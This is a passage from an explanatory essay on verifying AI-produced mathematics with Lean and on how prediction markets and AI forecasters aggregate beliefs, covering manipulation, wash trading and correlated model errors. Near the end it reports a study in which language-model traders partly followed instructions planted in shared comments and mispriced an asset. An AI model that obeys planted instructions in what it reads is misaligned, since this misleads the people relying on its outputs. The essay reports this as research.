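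over the measurements they set aside. Here |*F*obs| is the measured strength of a scattered ray (its amplitude), and |*F*calc| is the strength that the model predicts. A model that owes too much to a wrong guess will usually predict these measurements badly. Even a correct shape wouldn't show whether the crab's nerves respond to capsaicin. For that, someone has to apply it and record from the nerve.

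### A program that checks every step

Mathematicians can check a proof without any experiment by writing the theorem and proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify them. Lean's kernel, a small fixed program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by set rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already checked. The kernel doesn't learn from data, and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. If somebody secretly replaced an AI author with a careless one, the kernel would still reject invalid steps, so it passes the test borrowed from voting machines. The kernel could have a bug, but people can also check the proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote.

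People must still check that the formal statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the kernel would accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. The proof is valid under Lean's definition, but someone who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand it.

Subtler mismatches can get past experts. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe one from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. The proof bounds how densely a packing *V* can fill a ball of radius *r*:

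$$\text{density}(V,r)\le \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}+\frac{c}{r}$$

The intended statement has one constant *c* that works for all packings, but the formal version lets *c* differ from packing to packing. The difference is like that between one woman being everybody's mother and everybody having a mother.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully take over checking whether a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would first need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. AI can still help people find mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed 50 formal statements. AI audits then revealed mistakes in 11 of them, which the researchers confirmed and fixed.

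A proof written in ordinary language may also differ from the Lean proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof, which claimed that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1=(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

Setting *x* = 0 gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the equation is wrong. When ChatGPT was asked to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, which showed that the theorem was true but not that the original argument worked.

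Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean version. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

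In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it. These mathematicians know what they don't understand, so they aren't under the illusion Messeri and Crockett fear. That illusion seems more likely when an AI system gives a smooth explanation that nobody feels the need to question.

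### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day, OpenAI took down three of the manuscripts. A wrong sign had broken the reasoning in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction that failed for the same reason. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Reports differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the sign error.

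Outside checks have covered only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the families for new mathematical ideas and left their validity for later study. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. The extra length makes the proofs harder to read but does not make them wrong.

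By late November, Infobae's count of withdrawals was still three. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge how often it succeeds.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof and three further reviews by OpenAI's tools found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. Repeated approval from similar AI systems is therefore weak evidence that a proof is sound.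 An error that one of them reports is still worth checking, because a person can usually confirm it.

### Experts who depend on AI

Even before AI, most people couldn't check a proof about fluids or run an experiment on prawns. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that this needn't make their beliefs irrational. Someone can have good reason to believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think that an expert does. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone.

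Hardwig seems right, and his argument means that a cook doesn't need to study crabs before deciding how to kill one. But the argument only works if somebody has the evidence. If a biologist takes her summary of the research from a chatbot, a colleague cites her, and a journalist quotes them both, the cook may be trusting three people who haven't read the studies.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they use the same tools. Suppose five experts each get a question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, most of them will be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. If all five pass on the answer of one AI system that is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong in 10% of cases.

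Non-experts usually judge experts by signs such as publications, references and a confident command of the subject, and AI has made these signs easier to fake. In August 2026, a critic claimed that one of OpenAI's earlier proofs failed to meet a condition of the problem. Kallel and El Louadi report that the critique appeared machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, but the dispute continued, and some people asked chatbots which side was right and accepted the answer. It would have been more useful to ask which specialist had read the formal statement and whether that specialist worked for OpenAI.

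### Which checks people can afford

A charity campaigning against boiling lobsters could look up every reference in its report in an afternoon and read the main papers within a week or two. Any organisation that publishes scientific claims can do this for the few studies its case depends on, but it still has to decide how many others to sample, and it has to keep people who know how to check them.

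Replications and expert reading are slower. A new prawn experiment may take months, which is reasonable for a law that will last for decades but too long for a cook who has to decide now how to treat a lobster. The August proofs came to 20.6 megabytes of Lean code, but people needed to read only the statements, which took up 55.6 kilobytes. Those statements contained 218 definitions written for them, so a specialist could need days to read them properly. OpenAI estimated that the average result in the 722 manuscripts took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of reasoning. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, one person would need about 28 years to check them all.

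Some claims can't be checked because the evidence isn't available. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, so nobody else can test the claim until the proof is published. By contrast, no publication or experiment would let anyone feel what a lobster feels, so a cook has to act without knowing whether it feels anything. If she can stun the lobster first, she loses little by doing so and may spare it a great deal of suffering.

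## How prediction markets tie beliefs to events

A prediction market pays people who correctly predict an event, and it produces a forecast long before the outcome is known. For example, people can bet on whether an insect species will still live in a forest five years after a developer clears part of it, because biologists can go and look. A market couldn't settle bets on what a lobster feels, because nothing would ever show who had won.

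### What a price means

The simplest contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on the insect's extinction sells for 25 cents. A biologist who puts the risk at 40% expects each contract to be worth 40 cents, so she buys. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would sell. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody wants to trade further. People commonly read a price of 25 cents as a 25% chance.

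Economists disagree about how literally to take that reading. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the dispute. Charles Manski considered traders who don't mind risk and stake all their money on one side. Suppose they stake $100 in total and a contract on extinction costs 40 cents. The market balances if $40 buys 100 contracts on extinction and $60 buys 100 contracts on survival, at 60 cents each. So the price shows only that 40% of the money belongs to people who put the risk above 40%. The average belief could be anywhere between 16%, if those people put the risk barely above 40% and everyone else puts it at zero, and 64%, if they are certain of extinction and everyone else puts the risk just under 40%.

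Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that traders are usually more cautious than this. Under their assumptions, the price equals the average belief, weighted by how much money each trader has. If people with three-quarters of the money think the risk is 20% and the rest think it is 60%, the price is 30 cents. Some traders may also buy for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. An orchard owner could buy extinction contracts as insurance against losing her pollinators, and pay more than she expects to get back.

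Markets have a good record despite this. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected in 2008 that a poll records opinion on one day and isn't meant as a forecast. When they adjusted the polls for the way early leads tend to shrink, the polls did better than the market.

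A single event can't show that a price was wrong, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. People therefore check whether prices are right on average, for example whether about 40% of events priced at 40 cents happen. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, report that this is roughly true of Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with a play currency. A council that relies on one price for one forest has to trust that price based on the market's record on other questions.

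### A market with very few traders

A contract on an obscure insect might attract three biologists, who could wait weeks for someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a program that always offers to trade, at a price set by a fixed formula. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argued that such a program works with one trader or with many. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the advantages of the logarithmic version, which uses the cost function

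$$C(q)=b\,\ln\Big(\sum_i e^{q_i/b}\Big)$$

Here each *q* is the number of contracts that traders hold on one outcome, and *b* determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays the difference between *C* after her purchase and *C* before it. The price of an outcome is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Contracts on extinction and survival each cost 0.5, and *C* is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A biologist buys 138.6 contracts on extinction. Since *e* to the power 1.386 is 4, the price of extinction rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and *C* rises to 100 ln 5, or 160.9. She pays the difference, 91.6. If the insect dies out, she receives 138.6, a gain of 47.0, and if it survives, she loses 91.6.

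She expects to earn the most by moving the price to match her own belief. If she thinks the risk is 70%, moving the price to 0.7 earns her 8.2 on average, while moving it to 0.8 earns her 5.4. The council has to fund these winnings, but with two outcomes that start at 0.5 it can never lose more than 69.3. Choosing a larger *b* makes the price harder to move but raises the council's maximum loss.

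The same arithmetic shows what it costs to mislead people. If the true risk is 50%, a trader who pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.8 loses 22.3 on average, and whoever pushes it back gains 22.3. Other traders can therefore profit by correcting a manipulated price, but they will do so only if they know it is wrong and have money to bet.

### Attempts to move the price

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they had enough information to work out its value. In some sessions, the researchers paid some traders more when prices were higher. Those traders made higher offers, but the others adjusted which offers they accepted, and prices were no less accurate.

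A manipulator may care more about misleading the people who watch a market than about the price itself. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) gave some traders a stake in what outside observers would forecast. The traders tried to mislead the observers, but there was no sign that the observers' forecasts got worse. However, in an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that people who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and made worse decisions, even when nobody had manipulated it.

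Outside the laboratory, politicians have long bet on themselves to look more popular. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied such attempts in the US election markets of the early 20th century. Prices moved but soon returned close to their earlier levels. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets in the Iowa markets on the 2000 election, and again the effects faded quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it is hard to know what the historical prices would have been without the manipulation.

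To avoid that problem, the researchers randomly chose whether to buy enough contracts to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough to lower it by five, or leave it alone in each of 817 Manifold markets. No bet cost more than about $2. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets was 10 points at first, about 7.5 after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. A resident who opposes the clearing when the risk is above 25% could change her mind because somebody had spent $2 to move the price from 22% to 27%.

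Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effect lasted partly because traders learn from prices. Someone who sees the price rise may reasonably think another trader knows something, but if everyone thinks this way, nobody corrects the mistake. Markets with more traders recovered faster. So did markets on questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could find a separate estimate, although that difference could be due to chance. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars gave broadly similar results. Most markets in both experiments were small, averaging 27 traders in the first and 14 in the second, so the results don't show that a few dollars could shift a presidential election market for long.

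Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one rich one who overvalued the contract. The rich bettor needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their analysis gives a simple formula for the error once the price has settled:

$$\text{price error}=\rho\times\Delta$$

Here *ρ* is the rich bettor's share of the money and *Δ* is how far his valuation is from the truth. The 40% figure is only somewhat reassuring, because the simulated bettor was wrong by only 10 points. His 40% share would move the price by four points under the formula. A bettor who insisted on a value 50 points too high could move it just as far with 8% of the money. The error also faded more slowly when the other bettors relied entirely on the market price instead of their own information.

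A large bet isn't necessarily manipulation. Smart and colleagues recount that in 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Trump won, so the bet may have made the price more accurate.

It can also be hard to tell how many people's views a price reflects. In wash trading, people buy and sell between accounts they control, or with partners, to make a market look busy. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in Polymarket's public transaction records. They scored each account by how often it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted the scores based on which accounts it traded with, since wash traders deal mainly with each other. The method flagged nearly 25% of all trading up to October 2025, with a peak of almost 60% in December 2024. It flagged 17% of trading in election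 markets.

These are estimates, because no record shows for certain which trades were fake. According to Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, the team doesn't suggest that Polymarket was responsible. Traders may have hoped to qualify for a digital token that the company was expected to give to active users. Their trades don't necessarily distort the price, but they can make it look as though many people agreed on it. Someone who had read that busy markets are harder to manipulate might then trust the price too much.

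Total trading figures are also a poor guide because most individual questions attract little of the money. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, reports that monthly trading on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi rose from $26 billion to $53 billion between those months in 2026, largely because of sports. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 Polymarket contracts. Their average volume was about $109,000, but half drew less than $6,000.

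### Who decides what happened

A price is a forecast of what the settlement source will show, which can differ from what happened. The suspicious Paris temperature readings decided bets whether or not the air had warmed. Disputes can also arise when everyone agrees on the facts. In 2025, Polymarket users traded more than $100 million of contracts on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. At a NATO summit in late June, he wore a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit.

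The contract named a consensus of credible reporting as its settlement source. Traders disputed whether such a consensus existed, so the decision went to holders of a digital token called UMA, who vote on contested Polymarket contracts. They voted "No", and people who had bet on a suit lost. Critics complained that token holders could vote on contracts they had bet on. Better photographs wouldn't have settled the dispute, since everyone had seen the same ones and disagreed about what counts as a suit.

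A contract on the insect would need more careful wording. It might say that the species counts as extinct in the forest if two named survey teams set traps for three summers and catch no insects of that species. That leaves less to argue about, but the insects could survive somewhere the teams never looked. A contract on whether the developer had acted "recklessly" would be much worse, because whoever settled it would have to make a moral judgment, and traders would be betting on that person's opinion.

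Some traders know the outcome in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% of those on military action. In the 12 hours before the military action markets closed, more of the bets backed the winning outcome than the losing one.

The group warns that a high success rate doesn't prove insider trading, since the public may have misjudged the odds. Many people could also have won by betting on the same few attacks, which makes the 52% success rate weaker evidence than if each bet concerned a separate event. But bets priced at 35 cents or less should not win half the time, and soldiers and officials know about strikes before the public.

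Insider trading can make a price more accurate, because it brings in information that nobody else has. It can also drive away other traders, who don't want to bet against someone who already knows the answer. Worse, some insiders can decide the outcome. A developer could bet that a project will create fewer than 50 jobs, then hire 49 people.

### Events many years away

Even honest and well-informed traders have little reason to correct prices on distant events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the insect goes extinct within ten years sells for 8 cents, and a biologist is sure the insect will survive. She can pay 92 cents for a contract that pays $1 in ten years if it does, a total return of 8.7%. A bond that pays 4% a year would return 48% over the same period, so she buys the bond and the price stays at 8 cents.

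Someone who thinks a price of 8 cents understates the risk has to put up much less money than someone who thinks it overstates the risk, so he can trade more easily. Maresca explains that Werner Antweiler used this difference to show why prices for distant events drift towards 50%, making unlikely events look too likely and likely events look too unlikely. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before an event but off by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points for events further away.

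Kalshi began paying interest on open bets in 2024 and Polymarket followed in 2025, which makes it less costly for traders to wait for a bet to settle. Too few long contracts have ended since then to show whether this improves prices, so Maresca ran simulations in which language models played the traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error. Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that the simulated traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

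That is encouraging, though language models may trade more rationally than people. Maresca also gave the traders the same information for both periods, to isolate the effect of tying up money. People usually know less about the distant future, and paying interest on their bets doesn't change that. No rate of interest would make someone bet on a species' survival in 200 years, since neither side would live to collect.

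### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, calls for using markets to choose laws as well as to forecast events, a system now known as futarchy. Voters would say what they want, and their elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed law, traders would bet on what that measure would be if the law passed and if it didn't. Traders would get their money back on bets about the option that the country didn't choose. The law would pass if traders expected it to raise welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that he wanted to change how democracies gather information but "leave the value part alone".

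Independent agencies would measure welfare after the fact, with enough overlap and monitoring to deter corruption. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* also allows the measure to include acts that people consider good or bad in themselves. A town could therefore count breaking its promise to the forest's donor as a loss of welfare, though that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the promise rules out building.

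The market would never test whether the town's measure was a good one. Suppose traders correctly put the risk of losing the insect at 30%. If the measure assigns +10 to the jobs and −40 to the loss, the development's expected score is −2 and the town rejects it. If the measure assigns −5 to the loss instead, the expected score is 8.5 and the town builds. In both cases, traders profit by predicting the official score. Under the second measure, if the insect dies out and the residents are heartbroken, the agencies will still record a loss of 5, and traders who expected that will profit.

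Residents could vote for a different measure next time. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate as easily as Hanson's slogan implies, and Dewey's account of how people revise their ends supports him. Futarchy can accommodate changes in people's ends if they keep revising the measure, but they would have to work out those revisions outside the market.

### When a conditional price misleads

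Bets on what will happen if a law passes have another problem. They show what traders expect in cases where the law passes, which may differ from what the law causes. Suppose a council is considering a rescue programme that would raise the insect's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90% if the population is healthy and from 20% to 30% if it is failing.

The council's biologists will find out which state the population is in before the vote, but traders don't know yet. They consider the two equally likely, and expect the council to adopt the programme in 80% of the cases where the population is failing and 20% of the cases where it is healthy. Out of 100 such cases:

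| | Healthy populations | Failing populations | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the programme | 10 | 40 | 9 + 12 = 21 | 42% |
| Council doesn't adopt it | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |

The survival contract should therefore cost 42 cents if the council adopts the programme and 68 cents if it doesn't. Both prices are correct forecasts, but anyone who took the difference as the programme's effect would wrongly conclude that it lowers the insect's chance of survival by 26 percentage points. The forecast is lower if the council adopts the programme because adoption suggests that the biologists have found a failing population.

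The council could fix this by drawing lots to decide whether to adopt the programme, and voiding every bet if it decided any other way. It would then be equally likely to adopt the programme whether the population was healthy or failing. The prices would be 60 cents with the programme and 50 cents without it, and the difference of 10 points would be the true effect. The council could use the lottery in only one case out of 20, but it would have to obey the draw in that case, even if its biologists had just reported that the population was failing. Many residents would think that wrong. Traders would also get their money back in the other 19 cases, so they would have less reason to research the question.

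### What a contract can settle

For the woman deciding whether to support the development, a market could help with some questions and not others.

| Question | Could a contract settle it? |
|---|---|
| How many people will the site employ in three years? | Yes, from payroll records, if the developer can't profit by changing the number |
| Will the insect survive the next five years? | Yes, if the contract says who will look for it and how |
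| Will it survive the next century? | In principle, but few people would tie up money for so long |
| Did the council promise never to build there? | Only if a court or an archive is likely to provide an answer |
| Would a rescue programme help? | Only with a lottery or some other way to separate cause from selection |
| Is losing the insect four times as bad as the jobs are good? | No |

A market price on one of the first two questions could correct a chatbot that told her the risk was 10% when it was 40%, provided the traders hadn't relied on the same chatbot. The price would help most if it were well above or below 25%, the level at which she changes her mind, because a small error or a cheap manipulation couldn't then change her decision.

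A contract on how residents will answer next year's poll about the clearing could test forecasts of what they value, but neither the contract nor the poll could show whether the residents are right to value it.

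## AI traders and AI forecasters in markets and forecasting platforms

A market price doesn't show how much the traders relied on AI. Software appears to make most of the trades on Polymarket, but that doesn't mean AI makes the forecasts. Some programs trade at high speed by fixed rules, while AI forecasters use a language model to research a question and estimate a probability. Some people also ask a chatbot for advice and then place the bet themselves.

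### What the figures on bots measure

A fast trading program may make money betting on the insect's survival without estimating its chance of survival. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes a common strategy of buying both sides of a question when their prices add up to less than $1. If a contract on extinction costs 24 cents and one on survival costs 73 cents, the program pays 97 cents for a pair that will certainly pay $1. Such gaps may last only milliseconds, so the fastest program gets the 3-cent profit.

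In April 2026, Bloomberg published an analysis of every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025. Silverman, Popper and Patino report in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* that a small proportion of accounts did most of the trading. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* says Bloomberg found that 5% of accounts made up 75% of the volume.

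Bloomberg counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades in all. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor, devised this rule, which identifies busy accounts whether a person or software runs them. It would not count an AI forecaster that bets twice a week, or a person who bets occasionally and asks a chatbot each time, but it might count a person who bets on sport all day.

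Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* looked instead at when accounts placed orders. About one in 200 accounts placed orders in every hour of the day, and those accounts made more than six in ten trades. People have to sleep, so this is better evidence of automation than a count of trades, but it doesn't show whether a language model was involved. Both analyses cover only Polymarket because Kalshi doesn't release this kind of data, as Pew Research Center (2026) notes.

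Automated traders' profits in prediction markets aren't evidence of good forecasting. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reproduces Della Vedova's finding that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders did no better than a coin flip but earned $133 million by trading earlier and at better prices. Someone who pays 54 cents for contracts that win 51.3% of the time loses an average of 2.7 cents on each. A program that pays 47 cents for contracts that win half the time gains an average of 3 cents on each.

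### How good AI forecasters are

An AI forecaster is usually a standard language model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by the startup FutureSearch, whether colds would become half as common by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7%. Nobody can score that answer until 2040, so tests of AI forecasters mostly use questions whose answers will be known within a few weeks or months.

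Every season, hundreds of people and AI systems compete in the Metaculus Cup, forecasting things like oil prices and the spread of an outbreak. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours. According to the article, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

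A harder comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Research from 2015 found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with them on the institute's own test. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, all about events that haven't happened yet. This is an important safeguard because, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, many earlier claims of parity came from testing AI on past events, where the answers can leak into what it reads.

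In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim, objecting that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Good Judgment had also pointed out, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that most of the questions with known answers had been short-term.

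Another weakness of the questions taken from markets is that forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the chance that some would beat the price by luck, Dominus found none that clearly had. An AI system can therefore score well by staying close to the price. If the woman deciding about the forest asks such a system whether the market is right about the insect, its agreement gives her almost no further evidence, because it may only be repeating the price.

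In the newest direct comparison, which is also the closest, ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027.

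AI forecasters seem weaker on conditional questions, such as whether the insect will survive if the council adopts a rescue programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers think AI is still behind the best superforecasters, and they are preparing a new test.

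People could also ask an AI forecaster what the programme would cause, which an ordinary market can't settle. But nobody can observe the same forest both with and without the programme, so the answers are hard to check. The institute's researchers are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result differs. It is unclear whether skill at the game would carry over to forests.

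Nobody has measured how well AI forecasts events decades away. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, though there hasn't been time for a rigorous test.

Accurate forecasts don't always affect market prices, because a forecaster also has to bet well. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which six leading language models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31%. Wang and colleagues then replayed 58 archived trades using the same forecasts but different betting rules. Betting more when the forecast differed more from the price lost 55.5%, while a stricter set of rules gained 15.9%. The sample is small, but the 55.5% loss makes sense because a model that disagrees strongly with a price is often wrong.

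Some people have made a lot of money from AI forecasting. A developer at the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this are hard to interpret because small losses are rarely reported.

### Why a thousand forecasters can count as two

If many AI systems forecast the insect's survival and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates will cancel much of the error. Correlated errors don't cancel. Suppose that *N* forecasters are equally accurate, that each one's error has variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of the average error is then

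$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of *n* independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters count as | A thousand count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
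| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each forecaster's error variance comes from something they all share, such as the same mistaken article. Adding forecasters averages out the other half but does not reduce the shared error.

A low effective number means that the forecasters' agreement adds little to what any one of them would have told her. It doesn't mean the forecasts are bad. Ten forecasters who make the same tiny errors are more useful than ten who make large, unrelated ones.

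In June 2026, Begin, Gho and colleagues measured this correlation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of a small language model bet on quiz questions, using the logarithmic pricing rule described earlier. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and using 40 copies didn't help. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.40).

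Part of the cause seems to be a stage of training that teaches models to favour the kinds of answers people prefer, which may also lead them to make the same mistakes. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75.

These figures may not apply to the best AI forecasters. Most of the models were small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, where models are especially likely to share mistakes. The copies also had no research of their own. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points. That also shows that adding more bots doesn't help by itself, although the weaker bots may have lowered the team's score even if their errors were unrelated.

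### When AI traders have different information

Markets are most useful when each trader knows something the others don't. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three AI traders separate clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. They had to work out each other's clues by watching the price. In the two easier versions, the typical market ended with the correct answer priced at almost $1. That price was 73 cents in a harder version and 50 cents, no better than guessing, in the hardest. The hardest version required traders to reason about what others had inferred from someone else's trade, which people also struggle to do. Newer models did better in the first three versions but not in the hardest, where they tended to leave the price near 50 cents, whereas earlier models had sometimes been confidently wrong. A price near 50 cents is the better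 failure because observers can see that the market hasn't found the answer.

These results are compatible with Begin and colleagues' findings. If three AI traders each have an unpublished survey of the insect, their trades could combine the surveys' information in one price, but three copies of a trader that have all read the same web page have no separate information to combine.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated trading in an asset whose true value changed twice. The price followed the true value more closely as they replaced more of the random traders with language models, though the models had access to a signal of that value. The team then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the average pricing error reached five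 to seven times its baseline level.

The comments also included instructions to use a lower estimate, so the models were partly following instructions. Real news is rarely unanimous, and the experiment had no human traders for comparison. Still, it shows that similarity between traders can make a price better or worse, depending on whether what they have all read is true.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar trades, even after allowing for their response to the gap between price and value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is less encouraging than Begin and colleagues' finding that mixing models helps. But Begin and colleagues studied small models' quiz answers, not trades by more capable models, so it isn't clear how much variety a market gains by having several companies' models in it.

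### Shared sources and AI settlement

AI forecasters that search the web could all pick up the same false report, even if their models had nothing in common. They can also miss the same information. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can. Every AI forecast could miss a survey on such a page, even though any resident could open it. Private data can reduce this problem, and Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets.

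AI can also influence which forecasts are made. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's cofounder says the most advanced systems can write their own forecasting questions and answer them. They might produce questions that people would overlook. But a system that drew its questions from databases wouldn't generate one about a family's well if nobody had tested the water.

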